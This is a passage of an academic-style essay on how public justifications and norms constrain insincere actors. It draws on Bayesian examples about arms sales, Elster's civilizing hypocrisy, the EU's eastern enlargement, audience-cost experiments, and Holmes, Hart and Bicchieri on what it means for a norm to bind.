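| The government accepts the norm | It gives up a profitable sale | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | about 0.86 |

A government that accepts the norm will nearly always defend a sale that seems to break it, but so will almost as many governments that don't, since a defence takes little effort and may save an aid agreement. Hearing the defence therefore raises the probability that the government accepts the norm only from 0.50 to about 0.53, much as we would expect from Goldsmith and Posner's argument.

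The same stated reason is much better evidence about the audience, because most governments would not prepare an explanation if no parliament or ally would punish an unexplained sale.

Even governments that accept the norm give up a profitable sale with a probability of only 0.3, because many people fail to live up to standards they hold. Giving up a sale is still strong evidence that a government accepts the norm, because other governments do it even more rarely. Going ahead with the sale is only weak evidence against acceptance. It lowers the probability of acceptance from 0.50 to about 0.42, since most governments would have gone ahead whether or not they accepted the norm.

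The absence of a stated defence is more informative than its presence. If the government says nothing, the ratio for acceptance is 0.1 divided by 0.2, and the probability of acceptance falls to about 0.33. The probability that an audience enforces the norm falls much further, to about 0.16.

The 0.2 in the second row is the most open to challenge. Goldsmith and Posner argue that governments may use legal language to look stable or to coordinate, and they could have either purpose even if nobody would punish a breach of this norm. A partner that cuts ties with a government because it seems erratic is protecting itself and may not care about the protesters. If these purposes raise the 0.2 to 0.6, the ratio drops to about 1.4 and the probability of enforcement to about 0.59.

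Observers can compare cases to find out which number is more accurate. If the government defends the helicopter sale before a parliament that can block it, but offers no reasons for a similar sale that no one can penalise, the lower number looks right. If it produces the same legal paragraph for every sale, whoever is listening, the paragraph is little evidence about enforcement. Researchers can also measure the punishment directly, as in experiments on whether voters withdraw support from leaders who break their word.

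### When restraint also pays

Now suppose the exporter cancels the sale, and we learn that the buyer was running out of money. Fairfield and Charman explain why the buyer's finances matter with a murder case in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger. It is much weaker if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken the glove and left it there. "Somebody else did it" could mean either, so a detective has to ask how likely the police would be to find the glove in each case.

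The hypothesis that the government does not accept the norm also allows several explanations for a cancellation. If the buyer is solvent, such a government would cancel with a probability of only 0.05, as in the table. Suppose that a buyer in financial trouble gives any government a separate 20% chance of cancelling for commercial reasons alone. A government that accepts the norm then goes ahead with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so it cancels with a probability of 0.44. For a government that does not accept the norm, the same calculation gives 0.24. The ratio of the two cancellation probabilities falls from 6 to about 1.8, and the probability that a government that cancels accepts the norm falls from about 0.86 to about 0.65. If the commercial reason alone would lead half of all governments to cancel, that probability is about 0.55.

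Spence's example fails in the same way. He noted that education may have other returns, such as enjoyment or status, which an applicant would add to the wage. If everyone got pleasure worth 1 from studying, a less productive applicant would end up with 1.5 by studying and only 1 otherwise. Both groups would then study, and the employer could no longer use the degree to tell them apart.

A commercial motive weakens the evidence for acceptance but does not rule acceptance out, because a government may have cancelled for both reasons. Fairfield and Charman suggest splitting such a case into hypotheses that give each motive a different weight. For presidents who broke promises to protect their countries' industries, they list five, ranging from mainly wanting to serve voters to mainly wanting personal gain, with three mixtures in between. The most useful new evidence about the exporter would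 be how it treats a second customer with the same record and plenty of money. If the government turns that customer away as well, the first buyer's debts no longer explain its conduct. The same problem arises when an AI developer holds back a model it could not yet afford to run for many customers.

Fear of punishment, like an insolvent buyer, makes a cancelled sale weaker evidence that a government accepts the norm. The figure of 0.05 rests on the assumption that nobody would penalise the sale. If sanctions were likely, a government indifferent to the norm would often cancel too, and the cancellation would be better evidence of enforcement than of acceptance. The best evidence of acceptance is restraint that no audience would have noticed, so outsiders seldom learn of it.

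### What adds weight to a statement

A statement is stronger evidence when speakers are less likely to make it if it is false. A penalty for lying can have this effect. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no direct penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where speakers can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose that 90% of governments that believed the helicopters would stay at the border would say so, as the exporter did, and that 80% of those that did not believe it would say the same. If ministers must make the claim to a committee that can remove them for misleading it, the 80% might fall to 30%. The ratio of the two rates would then rise from 1.125 to 3, and the probability that the exporter believed its claim, starting from 0.5, would be 0.75 instead of about 0.53. A harsh penalty may also deter honest ministers who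 worry about being wrong. If only 60% of them still make the claim, the ratio is 2. The penalty also depends on someone being able to expose the lie. A committee can find out where the helicopters went, but it can hardly find out what the minister privately thinks of the norm.

Specific claims are easier to disprove than vague ones. "We have received assurances" is compatible with almost anything that happens later, whereas "twelve unarmed helicopters, at two named bases" is false if a journalist photographs a thirteenth. A liar risks little by inventing details until somebody checks, so details add weight only where inspectors or reporters can get to the bases. Even details that nobody can check reveal something about the audience, since a government that volunteers that the helicopters are unarmed probably expects people to ask. If a government could easily prove its claim but refuses to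 give any details, listeners have reason to suspect that the details are unfavorable.

According to Farrell and Rabin, people judge whether to believe a statement by starting from the usual meaning of its words and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" The question is hard to answer when the statement goes against the speaker's interest. Suppose that 20% of governments that accept the norm would admit that an earlier sale had broken it, but only 2% of those that don't accept it would. Admissions are rare in both groups, but they are ten times as likely from a government that accepts the norm, so an admission raises the probability of acceptance from 0.5 to about 0.91.

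It can be hard to tell whether a statement really goes against the speaker's interest. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions and argued that some sellers ask a round price to signal that they will accept less in order to sell faster. Typing a round number is free, but buyers who believe the signal offer less. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower, but they were also 15% to 25% more likely to sell, so the signal benefited the sellers too. A minister who confesses to a small breach may likewise be trying to make a later denial more believable.

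Timing matters because a speaker who already knows the outcome can choose a reason to fit it. Suppose there are four plausible criteria for approving an arms sale, and the buyer meets only one. A government that wants the sale for other reasons will cite that criterion almost every time if it explains itself afterwards, but only about a quarter of the time if it has to publish a single criterion before it knows who will apply. A government that really uses the criterion would name it in either case. Early publication therefore makes the second government about four times as likely as the first to name the criterion, instead of about equally likely. Publishing early does not help if the speaker can foresee what it will need to excuse. The mothers in *Anticipatory Accounts* who expected to give up breastfeeding, for example, had their reasons ready well in advance.

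Repeated defences by one government add less evidence than they seem to, because they are seldom independent. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence can be multiplied, so ten independent defences at 1.125 each would give a combined ratio of about 3.2 and a probability of 0.76. If one press office drafted all ten of the exporter's defences, the combined ratio stays close to 1.125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar error in the 1964 robbery case against Janet and Malcolm Collins in Los Angeles. A mathematician multiplied the frequencies of traits such as a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible, and arrived at odds of 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted the couple, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict, partly because the traits were not independent, since men with beards often have moustaches too.

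## How the need to justify limits conduct without sincere belief

A stated reason can affect what an actor does next even if the actor never believed it. Someone who claims to act on a principle gives listeners a standard for judging later acts, and some acts that would have been useful to the speaker don't meet that standard. Historians, political scientists and psychologists have looked for this effect and disagree about how strong it is.

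### Bolingbroke in opposition

Henry St John, Viscount Bolingbroke, spent the late 1720s and early 1730s trying to bring down Sir Robert Walpole, who led the British government. He had personal reasons. He had fled to France in 1715 and served the exiled Stuart claimant to the throne, and even after his pardon he remained shut out of the House of Lords. In *The Craftsman*, a journal he helped found, he and his allies claimed to be patriots defending the constitution.

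Historians who followed Lewis Namier explained eighteenth-century politics by patronage and personal ambition, and had little use for the claim that having to justify conduct limits it. According to The New York Review of Books, they dismissed Bolingbroke's ideas as self-interested "flapdoodle" but never asked why he had produced those ideas rather than others.

Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, answered the question of how the need to justify conduct can limit it without sincere belief in a 1974 essay on the campaign against Walpole. In *Moral principles and social change*, Skinner (2012) describes the view he opposes, that public figures invoke high principles only to rationalise what they have done for other motives. He granted, for the sake of argument, that Bolingbroke's motives were as low as the Namierites thought.

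Many people in the 1720s regarded organised opposition to the king's ministers as close to disloyalty. Bolingbroke therefore needed a reason for opposing Walpole that his listeners already respected. He could not invent one, because a principle that nobody else held would not have made him look any better. The Whigs, Walpole's own party, had long taught that the Crown could destroy a free constitution by keeping a standing army in peacetime or by buying members of Parliament with paid posts and pensions. Bolingbroke's group repeatedly attacked Walpole over both. To keep looking like patriots, they had to act as patriots would and avoid quarrels that only a faction would have picked.

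On this account, Bolingbroke may have opposed Walpole out of ambition, but we need the principle he invoked, whether or not he believed in it, to explain why he opposed him over soldiers and pensions.

Bolingbroke may instead have chosen his principle to fit his policies. If he already wanted to attack the army and the pensions and then looked for a principle to justify it, the principle did not limit his conduct. Better evidence would be something useful that he gave up because he could not reconcile it with patriotism, but such omissions rarely leave a record.

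The harm to a politician who abandons the principle is easier to see. William Pulteney, Bolingbroke's main ally in the House of Commons, had spent years denouncing the way Walpole bought support. When Walpole fell in 1742, Pulteney accepted an earldom, and his popularity collapsed. His professed principles did not stop him from taking the title, but he lost much more popularity by taking it than a politician who had never claimed to be above such rewards would have.

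### Consistency and a suspiciously good fit

The political theorist Jon Elster described two pressures on a speaker who uses principles as a cover for self-interest. One is the consistency constraint, which arises because being seen to give incompatible justifications harms the speaker. Suppose a government closes its coastal waters to foreign trawlers and says it must protect the cod. When its own fishing fleet asks for a larger catch the next year, foreign governments will repeat the argument about the cod. The government can still allow the larger catch, but it will have to explain what has changed.

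The need to justify conduct can constrain people who don't believe their own justifications only if listeners mind inconsistency. *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* suggests why they do. People gain from seeming committed to a norm, so some will pretend to be, and a norm against hypocrisy discourages the pretence. On this view, condemning hypocrites helps keep statements of principle credible.

Under the imperfection constraint, a speaker has to justify their position with a principle that doesn't fully match their interest, and so has to give something up. A principle that matched it at every point would be too blatantly self-serving to persuade anyone.

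A factory owner who wants a £1,000,000 grant from the local council might propose a rule under which only his factory qualifies. If the council has a 5% chance of accepting such an obviously self-serving rule, the proposal is worth £50,000 to him on average. He could instead propose splitting the money equally among all ten small employers in his poor district. If the council has a 60% chance of accepting that rule, his £100,000 share is worth £60,000 on average. He therefore proposes the broader rule, which gives nine other firms the same chance of a grant even though he doesn't care about them.

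The margin is narrow, and he would go back to the self-serving rule if its chance of getting past the council rose above 6%. The constraint depends on how suspicious the councillors are, so a council that never asked who would qualify would not constrain him.

Elster called this effect the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Damele, in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, quotes him as suggesting that even speakers with "purely self-interested" concerns may have to replace selfish arguments with impartial ones.

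But speakers can change their language without changing what they do. In *Strategic Uses of Argument* (1995), Elster observed that negotiators often try to pass off their threats as something milder. At the 1787 convention that drafted the United States constitution, for example, Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the large states that if they dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. According to James Madison's notes, he added that he did not mean "to intimidate or alarm." Bedford had politely recast a threat as a prediction, but the large states had as much reason to worry as before. Hypocrisy civilises conduct only when the more respectable argument requires a different act.

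### The European Union's eastern enlargement

The best-known case of governments being held to their own words is the European Union's decision to admit the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe. In *The Community Trap* (2001), Schimmelfennig asked why the Union opened membership negotiations in 1998 when most of its members had wanted to put off the decision.

He divided the member states into "drivers", which wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement, and "brakemen", which did not. To limit the negotiations' influence on this classification, he used the positions that governments had taken before 1993, except for the three countries that joined in 1995. Among the twelve members before 1995, only Britain, Denmark and Germany were drivers.

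Most governments' positions followed their interests. Germany accounted for about 27% of the Union's output but about 41% of its exports to the region, while France accounted for about 18% of the output and only about 7% of the exports. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland received the most from the Union's budget and stood to lose farm payments and regional aid to poorer newcomers. Britain had few economic reasons to favour enlargement. Schimmelfennig reports the usual explanation for British support, which is that Conservative governments hoped enlargement would make the Union looser.

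The applicants had almost no bargaining power. Most of them did between 40% and 65% of their trade with the Union, while the whole region accounted for no more than about 5% of Union members' external trade on average. Britain and Germany could not credibly threaten to leave the other members and form a new bloc with the East, because both had far more at stake in the existing Union. The first result was consistent with this balance of power. The association agreements, the first of which were concluded in December 1991, gave the applicants freer trade in most industrial goods but made exceptions for farm products, textiles, coal and steel, in which the applicants could compete. The agreements mentioned membership only as the applicants' goal.

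In 1993, however, the member governments declared in Copenhagen that the associated countries "shall become members", and in March 1998 they began negotiations with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia. Neither trade nor the budget had changed enough to explain this.

Schimmelfennig's explanation is "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments based on norms. Since the 1950s, West European governments had justified integration as a project for all of Europe's liberal democracies, and their founding treaty allowed any European state to apply. The applicants and their supporters contrasted those words with the Union's policy. They could also point out that Greece, Spain and Portugal had all joined within about twelve years of the end of their dictatorships. A Spanish minister who argued that Poland was too poor and too agricultural would have been repeating the case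 against Spain. The brakemen could not openly oppose enlargement or threaten a veto without damaging their credibility as members of the community, and Schimmelfennig concludes that they were rhetorically entrapped.

The choice of countries gives his account some support. All five that the Union selected in 1997 for these negotiations had the top score for political rights and the second-best score for civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organisation. Four of the five that had to wait scored worse on at least one of these measures. The fifth, Lithuania, had the same scores as the selected countries, but the European Commission, the Union's executive, cited its weak economy. As Schimmelfennig acknowledges, self-interested members would also prefer stable democracies, which are easier to work with, so the scores alone cannot show that the norm influenced the choice. The stronger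 evidence is that governments with little to gain, and in some cases much to lose, gave way without compensation.

Each government could still veto the final treaties, so a promise made in 1993 bound it less than it seemed to. Eight of the ten countries joined in 2004, but their farmers began with direct payments at 25% of the level in the older member states, and the older members could keep out their workers for up to seven years. Governments could not argue in the language of European unity that Poland did not belong, but they could argue that farm policy needed a transition period, and the reluctant ones used that argument to recover part of what they had conceded.

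Turkey's bid to join the European Union fared worse under the same norm. Negotiations opened in 2005 and later stalled. Governments that opposed Turkish membership for other reasons could point to the state of its courts and press, an objection the Union's principles allowed.

This account does not require anyone in Madrid or Paris to have sincerely changed their mind. Krebs and Jackson (2007) generalize this point in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*. They consider persuasion a poor basis for research, partly because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a speaker's beliefs have changed, and propose studying argument as a form of coercion. In their model, a claimant and an opponent argue in front of a public. The claimant wins if the opponent has no reply left that the public would accept, and the opponent's private opinion does not affect the outcome.

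They illustrate the model with the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority in Israel whose men the state has conscripted since 1956. Druze leaders argued that citizens who carried the same burdens deserved the same rights. Jewish politicians who had described military service as the mark of a full citizen found this hard to answer. Most Muslim and Christian Arab citizens did not serve, so the same politicians could reject their demands without contradicting themselves.

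### What a broken public commitment costs

These histories share a weakness, since nobody can rerun them without the public statement. Experiments can make that comparison on a small scale. Much of this experimental work concerns audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public commitment and then breaking it.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, surveyed 1,127 American adults. Everyone read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. For some, the US president had said from the start that the United States would stay out. For others, the president had threatened to push the invaders back. In both versions the United States did nothing and the invasion succeeded, so the only difference was the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among those who had read about the threat. The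 gap was larger when the president had gone further before backing down, for instance by deploying troops.

Part of the penalty voters impose on a president who backs down from a threat seems to be for inconsistency rather than weakness. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy and colleagues tested this by including a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then intervened. Intervening is not weak, but that president still lost support, although less than one who failed to carry out a threat.

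People who care about a policy may not mind if their leader breaks a promise about it. Chaudoin (2012) told Americans that their leader had broken an international trade agreement. Respondents who favored or opposed free trade reacted only weakly. The news moved only those with no opinion on trade. A leader whose supporters all want tariffs may therefore be able to ignore an earlier promise not to impose them.

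Real crises offer even less support for audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined international crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence that the mechanism had operated. They give several reasons, which have different implications for the constraint. One is that the public cares more about whether the policy was good than whether it matched an earlier speech. This agrees with Chaudoin's result and counts against the constraint.

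Another reason is that leaders think unambiguous threats are imprudent. This is compatible with a strong constraint. If presidents expect to be punished for empty threats, they will make vague ones, and the historical record will contain few broken commitments like the hypothetical ones in Tomz's survey. Vague threats also help leaders avoid the constraint, because a president who has said that an invasion "would have serious consequences" can later describe almost any response as serious.

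### Reasons that lower the cost

In Tomz's experiment, the president backed down without explaining why. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz included scenarios in which the president justified the retreat by citing new information. The justification greatly reduced the penalty for backing down, while it made little difference whether the president belonged to the respondent's own party. Voters have good reason to make this allowance, since they wouldn't want a president to start a war based on intelligence that had turned out to be wrong. But the public usually can't inspect the new information, so a president who lost his nerve can claim to have received some.

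Governments that break international law also have a choice of explanations. Morse and Pratt (2022) argue in *Strategies of Contestation* that leaders dispute alleged violations to protect their image with citizens, and they divide that image into morality, performance, lawfulness and allegiance. A government that detains asylum seekers in breach of a treaty might argue that the treaty does not cover people who arrive by sea, which defends its lawfulness. Or it might say that it puts its own citizens first, which appeals to allegiance and leaves the legal charge unanswered. If voters accept the second answer, the government has escaped the norm by changing the standard by which they judge it.

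Some explanations are also harder to rebut than others. PoliSciData, which publishes summaries of political science research, describes a study of how the American public and a worldwide sample of diplomats responded to governments accused of violations. Both denials and claims about mitigating circumstances made the two groups less inclined to punish the government. A rebuttal from an international organisation worked well against a simple denial, but it only partly offset the effect of pleading special circumstances or arguing that the law did not apply.

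Inspectors can disprove a false statement about where the bombs fell, but an argument about whether the circumstances justified the bombing may never end. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a government confirms a rule when it defends its conduct as an exception to that rule, but the same defense may also be the government's most reliable way to avoid the consequences of breaking it.

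In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) studied American liberals deciding whether to post a tweet against the movement to defund the police. Other liberals might take such a tweet as a sign of racial prejudice. One version implied that the author had read credible scientific evidence before taking this position. In the other, the author appeared to have read it afterwards. Participants were more willing to post the first version. Other people also thought those who posted it were less prejudiced and imposed smaller social penalties on them.

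Bursztyn and colleagues call this "social cover". The tweets took the same position, so the difference came from how easily readers could infer a respectable motive from each one. Some of these liberals would have kept quiet without an acceptable reason to give, so the need for one limited what they did. In similar experiments, conservatives were more willing to express anti-immigrant views when they had a rationale. A justification can therefore free people to express unpopular views, whether those views are well supported or merely hostile.

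### Private letters and early warnings

If hypocrisy in front of an audience civilises people, they should behave better in public than in private. Naurin (2007) tested this on business lobbyists, assuming they were the political actors most used to plain bargaining. He obtained previously confidential lobbying letters and interviewed consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about how they would handle hypothetical scenarios.

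He concluded that earlier writers had overrated the good effects of publicity. His article *Backstage behaviour* reports that the results supported negotiation theory, which predicts that openness can hinder problem-solving and drive the parties further apart. But bargaining alone could not explain what the lobbyists did in private, because even there they adapted their arguments to what was acceptable in politics.

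One likely reason is that the official who reads a private letter will have to defend the decision to somebody else. A civil servant writing to a minister can repeat "small towns will lose their only employer" in a memo, but has little use for "our profits will fall." The need to justify can therefore apply in private meetings too, and publicity adds less to it than we would expect from Elster's argument.

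Knowing they will have to explain themselves makes people reason better only in some circumstances, according to Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review of psychological research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. People think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached a decision than about whether it turned out well.

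The benefit of having to justify a decision tends to disappear when the demand comes after the decision is made. Suppose a hospital manager has already picked a supplier when she learns that a committee will question her in a week. She is likely to spend that week collecting arguments for her choice, and she may become more convinced of it. If she hears about the committee before she opens the bids, but knows that its chairman favours a particular firm, she can save herself trouble by choosing that firm. She has much reason to look for the weaknesses in every bid only if she hears early and cannot guess the committee's preference.

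When a manager changes her conduct to match what she expects the chairman to prefer, because she will have to justify it, accountability has constrained her without improving her judgement. *Do the Right Thing* found something similar in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, held with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information.

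### How many justifications are available

*Justified ethicality* (Shalvi, Dana and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment that roughly measures how having a justification available affects lying. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning more money for higher numbers. Some rolled only once. Others rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but were meant to report only the first roll. Nobody else could see the die, so the researchers could not catch any individual lying, but they could compare the pattern of reports with what honest rolls would have produced.

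The participants who rolled three times reported numbers that looked like the highest of their three rolls. If they had cared only about money, they would all have reported a six. Those who rolled just once lied less. Shalvi and colleagues also found that people considered a lie less unethical when the reported number had appeared on a roll that did not count. The researchers suggest that people value being able to lie for money while still feeling honest.

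The extra rolls raise the chance of seeing at least one six, which is 1 − (5/6)ⁿ for *n* rolls. The table shows what would happen if everyone reported the best number they had seen.

| Rolls seen | Share reporting a six | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3.5 |
| 3 | 42% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 84% | 5.8 |

The first row matches complete honesty. With three rolls, people who follow this habit gain about 1.5 points on average, but 58% of them still report less than a six because they never rolled one. With ten rolls, the habit does little to limit what they report, and their reports are close to those of someone with no scruples. The habit stays the same in every row while the number of available excuses changes. The ten-roll figures are an extrapolation, and real participants might grow ashamed of an excuse that took ten rolls to find.

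The experiment isolates self-justification, since the participants did not have to justify their reports to anyone else. The result may be partly because people dislike large lies more than small ones and so inflate their reports only slightly. But that dislike would have applied just as much to those who rolled once, and they lied less.

Outside the laboratory, people seldom have to wait for chance to supply a justification. Effron (2024), in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*, points out that people need only imagination to claim what would have happened otherwise, and that nobody can rerun history to disprove the claim. A minister who breaks a promise on spending can always say that keeping it would have caused a recession. Large organisations also employ lawyers and press officers whose work includes finding another acceptable reason when one fails, so they can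 try many more justifications than a private person can.

The fewer plausible justifications an insincere actor has, the more the need to justify limits what it can do. An audience can reduce the supply by making the actor choose a reason before knowing which one will be convenient, as the experimenters did by allowing only one roll. It can also remember which reasons the actor has rejected from others. Spain had joined the European Community as a poor new democracy, so it could not easily tell Poland that poor new democracies should wait, though it could still argue for years about beef prices.

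## Whether a norm must be internalised to bind

A government that drops a useful argument for fear of looking inconsistent has changed its conduct but not its views. Writers who hold that only an internalised norm fully binds would say that the government has merely given way to pressure. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "bind", which has at least three senses.

Suppose a law forbids factories to dump solvent into a river, and the owner of a paint factory thinks the law is foolish. The law may bind her in any of three senses. It may be valid for her, meaning that it applies to her factory and she breaks it if she dumps solvent into the river. It may give her a reason to keep the solvent out of the river. Or it may change what she does, so that she pays to have the solvent treated when she would otherwise have dumped it.

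Any of these can be true without the others. A law against dumping solvent is still valid for an owner who has never heard of it and dumps solvent every night. In a country with no such law, the health of swimmers downstream could still be a reason not to dump. A gangster who demands money every month changes what the owner does without any valid rule.

A law's validity can't depend on the attitude of the person it governs, or she could exempt herself by despising it. Lawyers and philosophers have disagreed about whether validity depends on anyone's attitude, and about how far a norm can give reasons or change conduct without being accepted.

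### Holmes's bad man

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), advised anyone who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a bad man would. Such a man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics, but he wants to stay out of jail and keep his money as much as a good man does, so he wants to know what the courts are likely to do. Holmes concluded that a legal duty is nothing but a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting certain things.

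He applied this to contracts, writing that the duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't keep it. He also asked what difference a bad man would see between a fine and a tax of the same amount. If the paint-maker must pay £5,000 each time she empties the tank, her accounts are the same whether the law forbids the dumping or taxes it.

Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He called the law the "external deposit of our moral life" and asked his audience to set morality aside only while learning the law. *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (Luban, 1997) argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate the conclusions he meant to establish. Even on a modest reading, a law can change the conduct of a bad man who doesn't accept it, as long as he has a good lawyer and expects a court to act.

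### Hart's reply

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered theories of this kind in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he imagined a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money. People would say the victim was obliged to hand it over, Hart observed, but not that he had an obligation to. The claim that he was obliged is mostly about his beliefs and motives, since he expected harm and handed over the money to avoid it. Whether someone has an obligation doesn't depend on what he expects. A man who has bribed the police and the court may have no chance of being punished for avoiding military service, but he still has an obligation to report for it. That statement is clearly consistent, and it would contradict itself if "obligation" meant "likely punishment".

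Hart's more basic objection was that a prediction leaves out how people use rules. When the paint-maker dumps her solvent, her neighbours can predict that a court will fine her, but they also see the dumping as justifying the fine. In another chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart pointed out that a judge who declares a rule valid is giving part of the reason for the decision, not forecasting what the court will do.

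Hart accepted that enforcement matters. He thought people speak of obligations, rather than good manners, when the social pressure to conform is serious. He also granted that talking about anyone's legal duties would have little point if offenders generally went unpunished. His argument refutes Holmes's definition of a duty, but it gives the bad man no new motive to obey.

### What it means to accept a rule

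Hart accused Holmes of ignoring the "internal point of view", his term for the attitude of people who accept a rule as a standard of conduct. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) corrects several common misreadings of the term. One is that it means the view of anyone who lives under the law, as opposed to a visiting anthropologist. The bad man lives under the law but lacks the attitude Hart meant. If living under the law were enough, the bad man would have the internal point of view, and Hart could not have accused Holmes of ignoring it.

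Hart thought people could accept a rule without morally approving of it, though this is another point on which he is misread. They might accept it out of long-term self-interest, habit, or a wish to do as others do, and might even realise it was morally objectionable. Shapiro suggests that a judge might apply the law just to be paid. On Shapiro's reading of Hart, people who accept a rule intend to follow it, criticise others who break it, don't object when others make such criticisms, and use words like "ought" and "wrong" when criticising. A factory manager could do all of this about the solvent law while privately thinking that the river would survive.

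The legal philosophers Jules Coleman and Brian Leiter had objected that a norm can't become a real reason merely because most people treat it as one. Shapiro agrees, but thinks Hart was trying to explain how people who live under law can understand what they are doing, not why rules give them reasons. Habits alone would not make sense of talk about rights and duties. A person who accepts a rule reproaches himself for breaking it, but somebody who often says "um" doesn't reproach himself on the days when he says it less.

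Shapiro describes the internal point of view as "internalized", but this is weaker than internalising a norm in the sense of following it for its own sake. A judge who accepts the law for the salary might stop applying it if the salary stopped. Hart's theory therefore requires some people to accept rules, but it doesn't require anyone to internalise them in the stronger sense.

This leaves open what would give the paint-maker a reason to obey. A likely fine gives her a self-interested reason, whatever she thinks of the law. The swimmers' health may give her a moral reason, although philosophers disagree about whether it does if she doesn't care about them. Bernard Williams held that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it connects with something that person already cares about. His critics reply that a callous owner has the reason and ignores it. Neither view requires her to have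 internalised the norm, since even on Williams's view a wish to keep her licence would be enough to give her a reason to obey. Internalising a norm doesn't guarantee a good reason to follow it either. Few people would say that a man has a good reason to kill because he has internalised a duty to avenge insults.

### Why officials must accept the rules

Hart thought that officials had to accept certain rules for a legal system to exist, but that private citizens did not. He explained why using the example of an Oxfordshire County Council by-law. The by-law is valid because a minister's order gave the council the power to make it. The order is valid because a statute gave the minister that power, and the statute is valid because English courts follow the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule makes that rule valid. It exists only because courts and other officials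 use it to identify the law, and Hart called it the rule of recognition.

Suppose each judge applied Acts of Parliament only "for his part" and had no criticism of colleagues who ignored them. One court might then fine the paint-maker under the statute while another told her that the statute was not law. Hart argued that there would soon no longer be a single legal system. Judges must therefore treat the rule of recognition as a shared standard and regard departures from it as lapses.

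Citizens need only obey the law in general, and can do so from any motive. Hart accepted that, in an extreme case, only the officials might accept the system's tests of legal validity. He thought such a society might be "deplorably sheeplike" and its members might come to serious harm, but he saw little reason to deny that it had a legal system.

A law's validity therefore depends on acceptance by somebody, but not by the person it governs. A particular rule can be valid even if people generally disobey it. Shapiro's example is jaywalking, which may be illegal where everyone does it, because officials there still accept the rule of recognition that makes it illegal.

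Hart thought that a group without officials has rules only if its members widely accept them. Governments under customary international law are closer to this case, because they mostly have to judge one another. A ban on force can bind a government that respects it only out of fear, but the ban would no longer exist as a rule if no government used it as a standard for criticising the others.

### Norms that run on expectations

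Hart described how law could grow out of informal norms, but according to Pettit (2018), in *Social Norms and the Internal Point of View*, he did little to explain how those norms would have emerged. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential account of what keeps such norms going in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She begins with situations in which people's interests partly conflict. Let *R* be a rule for situations of type *S* in a population *P*. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* consists of people who each meet two conditions:

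1. **Knowledge:** the person knows that *R* exists and applies to situations of type *S*.
2. **Conditional preference:** the person prefers to follow *R* in such situations, provided that both of these expectations hold:
   - **Empirical expectation:** the person believes that enough of *P* follow *R* in *S*.
   - **Normative expectation:** the person believes that enough of *P* expect him or her to follow *R* in *S*. Some people also need to believe that the others may punish a breach.

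The population follows the norm only if enough of these people hold the expectations. Suppose that 80 of the 100 factory owners along a river would treat their solvent if they thought that at least 60 others did and that the others expected the same of them. If a newspaper then reports that only 40 factories treat theirs, and everyone believes it, all 80 owners may start dumping their solvent. By Bicchieri's definition the norm still exists, because the owners would return to it if their expectations recovered.

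None of the 80 has to value clean water for its own sake. Some may find the others' expectations reasonable, and some may only fear a boycott. In a 2009 experiment, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested how much expectations matter by having people divide money with a stranger. When participants learned that others approved of sharing but mostly kept the money, they tended to keep it too.

A norm can also affect people who are trying to escape it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, who mended leaking roofs at night to avoid neighbours' offers of help, which they would then have to repay. Other researchers have disputed Turnbull's picture of the Ik, but if the story is true, the Ik clearly expected the norm of repayment to be a burden.

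*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms without mentioning preferences. It counts any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval as a sanction. A behaviour is normative when people conventionally encourage it, or discourage its opposite, across a large group of strangers rather than just within a family. The convention persists because people follow precedent, and they may not know why they enforce it. Most people couldn't state a rule for how far apart to stand in conversation, but they recognise when somebody stands too close. The definition also helps with Holmes's puzzle about fines and taxes, since a £5,000 fine normally conveys disapproval, unlike a tax of the same amount.

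### Norms made of attitudes

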